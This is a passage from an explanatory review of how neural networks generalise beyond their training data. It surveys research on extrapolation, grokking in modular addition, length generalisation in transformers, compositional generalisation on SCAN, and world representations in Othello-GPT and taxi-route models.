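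Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how close trained networks come to the best possible chain. Across eight network sizes, the largest errors were 1.3 to 14.9 times the minimum possible with the same number of pieces. In another test, a network with twelve units learned x² between −3 and 3. When the number of training examples increased from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from ten to twelve. The extra data mostly improved where the bends were.

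ReLU networks extrapolate almost perfectly when the target is made of straight pieces and the training range includes every bend. For example, a network trained on |x| over an interval around 0 correctly extends both straight pieces. But a network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other forty-seven.

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that networks of tanh units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs, approach a constant far from the origin. GELU units, common in transformers, curve smoothly near zero but are nearly straight further out. A GELU network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

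The predictions of networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards a constant, rather than diverging, as inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern on eight datasets. The constant is roughly the best answer a network could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier means the class frequencies in training. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determined the output.

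### When networks extrapolate correctly

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes a straight line in any direction, though perhaps very far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this happens fairly close to the data for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in tiny steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope comes within ε of a fixed value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in predictions just outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines.

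Under a second theorem, the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of training examples increases, provided the examples extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training range were much larger. They connect this with shortcuts, since a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts also has no examples in some directions.

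Linear targets matter because many algorithms combine linear steps with one simple nonlinear operation. To find the shortest routes from a starting point through a road network, the Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats one update for every junction u:

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

A graph neural network also updates each point from its neighbours. If the designer builds in the minimum, the trained part has to learn only the addition, which is linear. If the network sums over neighbours instead, the trained part also has to approximate the minimum. Xu and colleagues tested both designs on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths, and the version with the built-in minimum was far more accurate. The gap was much smaller on graphs like those used in training. Even the better design extrapolated poorly after training on very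 sparse or very dense graphs.

### Exactness and the propagation rule

Rocha and colleagues turn this pattern into a strong, general form of the mechanism claim. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process behind the data, meaning that its parts and operations must correspond to those of the process on every allowed input. For x², a model that multiplies x by itself meets this condition despite rounding errors, but one that fits a chain of straight segments does not, however small its error on the training data.

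Whether a calculation is exact is a separate question from whether its result is discrete. The 0.22 chance of a storm in the barometer example follows exactly from the probabilities used to calculate it. A classifier that rounds its output to "yes" or "no" gives a discrete answer, but it still uses a fitted boundary to choose between them. How training found the structure doesn't matter, as long as the system uses that structure when it answers.

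Most systems mix exact and fitted parts. Rocha and colleagues propose that an output inherits the limits of all the fitted parts used to compute it, and only those. In one of their experiments, the target was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. Some networks computed r exactly and then used a fitted part to get from r to the answer. Their error at new angles (0.046) was close to their error on familiar inputs (0.049), because the fitted part receives only r. At new distances their error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks. You could predict from a diagram of the network that new distances would cause trouble, but not that the built-in symmetry would make the error larger.

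Small errors can also build up over a chain of fitted steps, so Rocha and colleagues expect explicit programs to do best on grid puzzles that need several precise operations. They derive a bound on the final error. If each of twenty steps adds an error of at most 0.0001 and can double any error it receives, the bound is about 105. If each step instead halves the error it receives, the bound stays below 0.0002. The need for exact steps in a long computation therefore depends on whether the steps amplify errors.

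### Settling 56.3 percent of distant queries

Rocha and colleagues use sin(x² + y²) to illustrate what the thesis implies about when to trust a model. The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats every 2π (about 6.28) in u. The 1,200 training points had u between 1 and 4.84, and the test points had u between 4.84 and 16. A search through formulas built from a fixed set of operations recovered the function exactly.

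Because the formula repeats, the answer at u = 8 is the same as at u = 1.72, which lies inside the training range. Every u from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16 also has a matching point inside the training range. These two ranges contained 56.3 percent of the test points. Six ordinary networks had an average error of 4.43 on these points, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. The networks differed from one another by only about a quarter of that error, so their agreement would have been a misleading sign of reliability. A detector based on distance from the training data would have rejected all these points, which on average lay further from the data than the other test points.

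The example shows that extrapolating far beyond the training range can be easy. But the training data covered only 0.61 of a period, and many other functions fit them equally well. The search excluded those functions because it considered only formulas from a limited set, which included sine. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula that still performed much better than the alternatives, and only its poor fit to the training data showed that it was wrong.

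Some argue that certifying what the data leave undetermined requires a model that assumes an exact hypothesis. Weaker assumptions can also be enough to warn that the data don't settle a prediction. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes estimating upper and lower bounds on a function, which are equal where there are data and can differ elsewhere.

### Exact answers or tolerable errors

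If generalising means giving the exact answer on every allowed input, however far from the training data, it requires causal or algorithmic representations almost by definition. A finite table of correct answers is still an exception. If some error is acceptable, the claim that generalising requires such representations needs further argument.

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem and list results that would refute it. One is a fitted approximation that exactly matches a nonlinear process even under shifts chosen to make the match fail, though an approximation can hardly do this. Another, which is easier to test, is a model whose errors outside the training range keep shrinking with more data, even though it cannot represent the process exactly.

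In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) proved that for certain very smooth functions, the error shrinks steadily with more examples, even on test points well outside the training range. Their theorem for neural networks uses specially constructed networks, but the error also fell in an experiment with a standard network.

The region where extrapolation works is limited. For example, polynomials of increasing degree can be fitted to exact values of 1/(1 + x²) between −1 and 1. Adcock and colleagues' condition for one variable implies that these fits converge to the function out to √2, about 1.41. Past that point they fail, although the curve looks no different there. The limit arises because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary number i. With noisy data, extrapolation can also amplify the noise exponentially as the degree rises.

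In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on data from one side of a phase transition in a physical system, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, and tested them on the other side. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values.

| System | Polynomial (%) | Neural network (%) |
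| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnet | 7.8 | 28.8 |
| Mixture that separates | 2.4 | 36.5 |
| Electron in a vibrating crystal | 3.5 | 39.5 |
| Superconductor, laboratory data | 11.9 | 23.1 |
| Fluid heated from below | 11.2 | 9.8 |

The polynomial did better than the network on the magnet and on three of the other four systems, although only the magnet's equation is exactly a polynomial of the kind fitted. The network did better on the heated fluid because its predictions level off, and the true temperatures beyond the fluid's transition do not depend on the strength of the heating. Errors tended to grow as a power of the distance between the training range and the transition. These results support requiring only that the model's form be close enough to the truth for the distance and error in question, rather than exact.

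### Who supplies the form

Designers often supply the curve's form by transforming the inputs in advance. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without such transformations, which replaced x with sin x and cos x in the first task and took logarithms in the other two. Errors are percentages of the average size of the true values.

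| Task outside the training range | Model | Original inputs (%) | Transformed inputs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sin x, from π to 3π | Network trained from scratch | 155.9 | 0.3 |
| sin x, from π to 3π | TabPFN, pretrained on tables | 226.2 | 0.1 |
| sin x, from π to 3π | TimesFM, pretrained on time series | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| x², from 2 to 10 | Network trained from scratch | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| x², from 2 to 10 | Straight-line fit | – | 3.2 |
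| Orbital periods of distant planets | Network trained from scratch | 79.0 | 60.9 |
| Orbital periods of distant planets | Straight-line fit | – | 3.8 |

The transformation for sin x makes the task nearly trivial, because the answer is one of the new inputs. Logarithms turn x² into a straight line, because log x² = 2 log x, and a straight-line fit extrapolates it well. The network failed even with the same logarithms, so suitable inputs were not enough, and the model also had to extrapolate from them correctly.

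A slightly wrong transformation can still help. In a periodic task with several inputs, Aguilar and colleagues set the frequency 10 percent too low and got an error of 0.258, compared with 0.008 at the right frequency and 0.554 with no transformation. They also tested tumour detection on tissue slides from an unseen hospital, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how the dyes absorb light raised the score from 0.754 to 0.984. Standardising each image's colour channels, with no model of the dyes, raised it to 0.987.

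Designers can put periodicity into the network's units instead. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a unit called Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a, and proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any well-behaved periodic function along the whole number line. Their trained network continued a sine wave at the right frequency, but its height was slightly wrong. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Snake networks often ended up with a frequency that was far too high, even when training could adjust it.

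A person chose the structure in all these cases, as with the built-in minimum and the exact computation of r. Rocha and colleagues conclude that scaling a network enlarges its fitted part but leaves the exact part unchanged. Their own formula search also relied on people to include sine among its operations. They accept that every learner depends on such choices, but argue that a list of operations is at least easy to inspect and dispute.

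TimesFM is a partial exception. Its error on the original inputs was only 8.9 percent, even without any explicit indication that the series was periodic, apparently because pretraining had given it a tendency to continue waves. Aguilar and colleagues then gave it values from a polynomial that stays within about 1 percent of the sine curve over the training range but departs from it sharply afterwards. TimesFM again forecast something close to a sine wave, and its error against the polynomial was 99.8 percent.

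## Small networks on tasks with a known rule: modular addition, longer inputs and new word combinations

In most of the curve-fitting experiments, researchers chose the sine, logarithm or minimum that made extrapolation work. Tasks with a known algorithm allow a clearer test of whether training can find such structure without help. Researchers train a small network from scratch, so they know exactly what its training data contained. They then compare its answers, and sometimes its weights, with the algorithm. The results range from complete success to complete failure, depending largely on how well the algorithm suits the network's architecture and how varied the training examples are.

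### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 3 + 5 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

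The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. A developer who stopped training when training accuracy levelled off would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It adds two angles with the identity

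cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for sines. Each possible answer c then receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

With modulus 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. The number 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. Their sum, 411.4 degrees, is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. The scores for 3 + 5 are the values of cos(2π(8 − c)/7):

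| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With modulus 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose a wrong answer. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

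Experiments on the network, as well as patterns in its weights, support this account, and few other networks meet the standard of the mechanism claim so clearly. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70 percent.

The network changed gradually, even though its test accuracy jumped suddenly. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised the training answers. Over the next 8,000 it built the circular algorithm, while its test accuracy hardly changed, and then it removed the memorised answers. *Weight decay*, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, seems to have caused the change, because the circular algorithm fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some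 similar pressure towards simplicity, the networks never generalised. With more training pairs, the delay disappeared.

This network learned its circular features without having them built in, so it is a counterexample to the general form of the training claim. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes these features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start out favourably come to dominate. The learned algorithm can vary. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found that other training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

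The shift in this experiment is very mild, however, because every number from 0 to 112 occurred in training and only some of the pairs were new. Each number also has its own input unit, as each digit did in Marcus's copying network, so a number that never occurred in training would have no useful place on the circle.

### Facts in one step or two

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a larger shift, in which a network had to reason with facts that it had learned but never used in reasoning. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts for each. In the *composition* task, the training data contained single facts, of the kind "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and conclusions that follow from two of them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Five percent of the facts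 appeared in training only as single facts and were not used in any of the conclusions.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new conclusions was at most 9.2 percent. After roughly fifty times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new conclusions from facts that had already appeared in other conclusions. On conclusions from the remaining 5 percent of facts, which had not appeared in any training conclusion, its accuracy was zero even after two million steps. Larger networks and larger sets of entities did not change this. A higher ratio of conclusions to facts helped the network learn the first kind of conclusion sooner, with hardly any delay after fitting the training data at 18 conclusions per fact, but accuracy on the second kind stayed at zero.

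In the *comparison* task, a network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to determine which of two entities was older. Ten percent of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a comparison. This network also needed long training, but it then generalised to comparisons based entirely on these facts.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues ran a network on one question, replaced one of its internal states with the corresponding state from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. In the composition network, the lower layers retrieve the first fact and pass "Michelle" to the upper layers, which retrieve her year of birth. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. During training, they stored only facts that had been used in the second step of reaching some conclusion.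 The comparison network retrieves both ages at once in its lower layers, and its upper layers only compare them. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, and learning the fact on its own puts the copy there.

If this explanation is correct, a composition network whose lower and upper layers share weights should be able to use one copy of each fact for both steps. When Wang and colleagues shared weights between the first four and last four layers, the network began to generalise to the withheld facts, though much more slowly than to familiar ones.

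I think this is good evidence for a moderate version of the mechanism claim, since the location of the facts inside the network explains both a success and a failure. The evidence for the training claim is mixed. The network learned a reusable procedure for comparison through ordinary training, but composition required a general change to the architecture, which did not include the rule.

Long training is also an unreliable sign that a network has such a circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers with shared layers can grok without using the generalising circuit, and can form the circuit without grokking.

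### Longer inputs and the memory they need

Ordinary addition allows a stronger test because the numbers can always get longer. In *It Ain't That Bad* (2024), small transformers learned to add three-digit numbers from 10,000 examples. They solved new three-digit sums almost perfectly but got every sum with longer numbers wrong, because they ignored all but the last three digits of each number. For example, they treated 1,349 + 2,705 as 349 + 705 and answered 1,054. The higher places had always contained zeros in training, so adding only the last three digits gave the same answers as true addition. Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers for a similar reason.

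In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to find out which architectures can do better. They ranked the tasks by the simplest kind of memory that is enough to solve them. Checking *parity*, whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, requires only one bit of memory. Reversing a string requires a stack, a memory from which only the last item added can be removed. Writing a string out twice requires a tape that can be read and written at any point.

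The models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, and the tests used strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that were correct in the best of ten runs. Guessing would score 20 percent on sorting and 50 percent on the other tasks. The recurrent network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and updates a state of fixed size. The next two columns show results for the same network with a stack or a tape added. An LSTM is a recurrent network that can also learn to count.

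| Task | Memory needed | RNN | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Write a string twice | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 56 | 54 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 52 |
| Sorting | Tape, or counting | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

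The recurrent networks mostly generalised on the tasks that their memory allowed. None of them generalised on multiplication, because it takes more steps than they could run. Transformers did not fit the ranking. They could sort, which requires only counting the symbols of each kind, but they failed on parity. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the signals that mark each symbol's position, which take unfamiliar values beyond position 40. The transformers in the table also had to answer in one pass, without writing down intermediate steps.

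Delétang and colleagues found signs of the right algorithms inside the successful networks. On the reversal task, the network with a stack added each symbol to the stack until the input ended, then took the symbols off one by one. The designers had supplied the stack, but the network learned how to use it during training. More data and longer training did not help networks with the wrong kind of memory. This supports the part of the training claim about architecture. The scores come from the best of ten runs, so they show that training can produce these algorithms, but not that it usually does.

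### Short programs for transformers

Transformers succeed on some long inputs and fail on others that look no harder to a person. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which. They defined RASP-L, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The programs can compare two positions in the input or move to the next one, but cannot do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

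One conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must also solve it, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

Copying illustrates the second condition. If no symbol occurs twice, a short program can copy the string by finding its last output symbol in the input and writing the symbol that follows. This method fails on the string abaab, because a is sometimes followed by b and sometimes by a. The program would have to keep track of exact positions, which RASP-L does not allow. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied strings of 50 perfectly, but they failed when symbols repeated.

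The transformers also generalised on sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and counting from one number to another, all of which have short programs. They did no better than chance on addition and parity, which lack short programs, when inputs were only five symbols longer than those in training. The third condition mattered too, since transformers that learned counting from sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

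Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to fix the failures, which is more convincing than explaining them afterwards. For addition, they gave matching digits the same letter and had the transformer write the units first, so that each carry depended only on the step before. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through all the digits. For parity, they had the transformer write the running result after each 1 in the string, and most networks trained on strings of more than 35 bits succeeded at 50. But writing out steps made the transformer worse at finding the most frequent symbol, because the steps required a longer program than the original task.

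The conjecture is about behaviour, so it supports the mechanism claim only indirectly. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a trained transformer's weights resemble the RASP-L program, although they found some evidence of this for counting.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture using a more precisely defined language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program counts the b's that come directly after an a and accepts the string if there is at least one. If such a program exists for a task, an idealised learner that prefers simple transformers and fits all inputs up to some length will also be right on inputs twice as long, once that length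 is large enough.

The same work explains why some tasks are hard. If a transformer uses one such algorithm at all lengths, the information passing from the first half of the input to the second grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Copying an arbitrary string requires all the information in it, so the transformer can't copy every string once the strings are long enough. Huang and colleagues proved that such a transformer also can't add long numbers, and that no C-RASP program can compute parity.

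A test of the theory used 17 simple formal languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of 101 to 150. Transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which a program exists and failed on the other four. One of those four requires only remembering whether the last letter other than *e* was *b*. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers can in principle express tasks on which they fail to generalise, so the existence of suitable weights is not enough for generalisation. The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be before generalisation begins.

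### Written steps and repeated layers

In theory, a transformer can carry out any computation if it can write down as many intermediate steps as it needs. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this power largely disappears if the transformer must also generalise to longer problems. With a fixed set of symbols and the usual ways of marking positions, the theory behind C-RASP guarantees generalisation only on tasks that a fixed number of parallel steps could solve, however many intermediate steps the transformer writes.

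One obstacle is finding the latest entry in a record, which becomes harder as the record grows. Suppose a switch starts at 0 and the transformer writes the switch's later settings as 1, 0, 1. To know the current setting, it must pick out the last entry. If it writes the changes instead (0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1), it only has to count the changes in each direction. Two changes to 1 and one to 0 leave the switch at 1. Another obstacle is referring to a particular place in the input, which Kraus and colleagues overcame by giving each place its own label. With both techniques and an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can in theory learn to imitate any computer program at any length.

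In these experiments, small transformers were trained on problems of up to length 30 and tested on problems of up to length 60. On parity, recording changes gave good results at twice the training length, where ordinary written steps failed. On tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, labels alone extended success to 1.7 times the training length, and labels with recorded changes did better still. These gains came from changing the format of the training data, not the architecture. But someone who knew the algorithm designed that format, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for most real problems.

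*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a method that needs less outside knowledge. A standard transformer answers problems slightly harder than those it has learned, trains on its own answers, and moves on to harder ones. It solved problems far beyond its original training range without anyone supplying further answers. On multiplication and mazes, errors built up from round to round unless the researchers filtered its answers before training. The method extends the training distribution in small steps, so the transformer only has to generalise slightly beyond it in each round.

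Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly, which removes the fixed limit on the number of steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) let the number of loops grow with the size of the problem and reported better results than earlier approaches on copying, parity and addition, three tasks with no known RASP-L program. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) also found that looped transformers had an advantage on sequences longer than those in training.

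Loops alone do not ensure that a transformer generalises to deeper nesting, however. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), looped transformers learned to evaluate expressions with up to two levels of nested brackets. On one task, accuracy fell from 100 percent at two levels to 10 percent at three and 5 percent at ten. A purpose-built design remained exact at every depth tested. The training data included only two depths, so it had little of the variety that Zhou and colleagues' third condition calls for.

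*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined two looped designs that do generalise and found different algorithms inside them. One keeps its intermediate result at a fixed position and steps through the relations to apply, while the other passes the result along the input from position to position. Both fail at extreme lengths because the internal states that carry the computation degrade and the networks can do little to correct them. Rocha and colleagues' bound on chains of fitted steps describes the same danger. So a network can have an identifiable algorithm and still not generalise without limit, because it carries out that algorithm only approximately.

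Extra loops can even make a model's answers worse. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a looped transformer that determines which points in a network are connected. After L loops, it can detect connections between points up to 3^L links apart, which is 27 after three loops and 243 after five. The paper gives guarantees on how much harder test problems can be than the training problems, and on when further loops start to make the answers worse.

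### Longer solutions instead of longer inputs

An input's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. A string of ten thousand a's is easy to describe, while a short logic puzzle can take many steps to solve. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, therefore propose testing models on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training example. They call success on such problems *complexity out-of-distribution generalisation* and suggest it as a definition of reasoning ability.

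One example is finding a path through a graph. The test graphs have about as many points as the training graphs, but the points lie further apart, so a solution takes more steps. Another is answering a question about a picture. A model trained on questions such as "What colour is the smallest ball?" might have to find a person with a certain laptop, then whoever sits in front of that person, then the object the second person is holding. These tests differ from tests of systematicity, which recombine a limited number of familiar parts, because the solutions can become arbitrarily complex.

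The proposal identifies what the length experiments were meant to measure, but it is hard to apply strictly. Samiei and colleagues define complexity as the length of the shortest possible description of a solution. No general method can compute this, so testers have to count reasoning steps or objects instead, and a model may find a shorter route than the one they counted. Testers also have to know the most complex solution in the training data, which is easy to determine for a small network trained from scratch but very difficult for a model trained on the web.

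More varied training data can help by ruling out shortcuts, as it did when Zhou and colleagues' transformers learned to count. Samiei and colleagues argue that more data cannot solve the problem, because some test will always need a more complex solution than any in training. That premise is true of every finite training set, but the conclusion does not follow, since recurrent networks learned parity from such sets and then solved strings of 500 bits. The premise does imply that coverage alone can never be enough, and that success depends on the learner's inductive biases.

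### New combinations of words

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity into a test for neural networks. A few short rules generate their dataset, SCAN, which pairs simple commands with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk and run" becomes WALK RUN.

When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random sample of commands, the networks got over 99 percent of the remaining commands right. When the test required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was about 21 percent. In another test, the training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, but included the other verbs in every kind of combination, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network got about 1 percent of the combinations with "jump" right. A network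 can thus answer nearly every command in a random test correctly without having a rule that applies to every verb.

The failure resembles the one in Wang and colleagues' composition task, where the network had also learned an item in isolation but had never needed to combine it with others during training. A person would infer from "walk twice" and "run twice" that "twice" works with every verb. The training loss in SCAN doesn't favour this inference, because a rule that excludes "jump" fits the data equally well.

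In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training so that such inferences did lower the loss. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small grammars, each with its own meanings for a set of invented words. For each grammar, the transformer received some worked examples and had to interpret new phrases. If the examples show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle, and "dax fep" three red circles, then the right answer to "wif fep" is three green circles. In the next grammar, "dax" might mean something else, so memorising its meaning doesn't help. Learning how to learn from a series of tasks is called *meta-learning*.

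On grammars it had not seen before, the trained network was about as accurate as people given the same examples, and it made some of the same kinds of mistakes. With similar training, a transformer got fewer than 1 percent of SCAN's new combinations with "jump" wrong, but it failed completely on SCAN's longer action sequences.

This is strong evidence against the view that systematic combination requires a special architecture or an outside symbolic system, because the network was of an ordinary kind and only its training tasks had changed. But Lake and Baroni had designed those tasks so that combining familiar parts was the way to succeed, and the test grammars came from the same generator as the training grammars. The network therefore had a lot of practice at working out new phrases from a few examples, even though it had not seen a phrase such as "wif fep" before. The comparison with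 people was also based only on answers, so it doesn't show whether the network applies explicit rules to variables or does something looser that gives the same results.

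## Orbits, street maps and Othello: what sequence models learn about the process behind their data

Most large models learn mainly by predicting what comes next, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video, rather than from training tasks designed like Lake and Baroni's. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not settle whether this gives them a model of the process behind the sequence, because the theorem does not cover agents whose goals are all one step away. To find out, researchers have trained networks on games, street maps and orbits, where they know the true process and can look for it in the network.

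### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The network received neither the rules nor the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01 percent of cases. They trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, so it had not simply memorised games.

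Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then let the network continue. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, its new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Since such boards never occur in training, the network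 must compute the legal moves from its internal representation of the squares.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6 percent of squares correctly, and adding a single vector to the activity at each layer flipped a disc in the network's record of the board. Late in the game, the network often identifies the legal moves before it has computed the whole board, so it probably also uses simpler rules that work when few squares are empty. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

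Othello-GPT is another counterexample to the general form of the training claim, because ordinary next-step prediction produced a structure that the network uses even on boards no legal game could reach.

### Good directions and an impossible map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of such a structure. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A move is valid unless the column is full, so a player who picks columns at random makes a valid move in over 99 percent of positions.

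They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. The *compression* test takes two routes that lead to the same place and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes routes that lead to different places and checks whether the model allows the continuations possible from only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the turns between them. One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from the shortest routes under varied traffic, and a third from random walks. The researchers also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. The true street map would score 100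 percent in every row.

| Test | Shortest routes (%) | Varied traffic (%) | Random walks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, detours on 1% of turns | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, detours on 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, detours on 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |

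The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so detours on 1 percent of turns affect roughly a third of them. The first model failed on about the same share, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model, adding a false street only when a route left no alternative. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional departures from a correct map.

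### The map inside the taxi model

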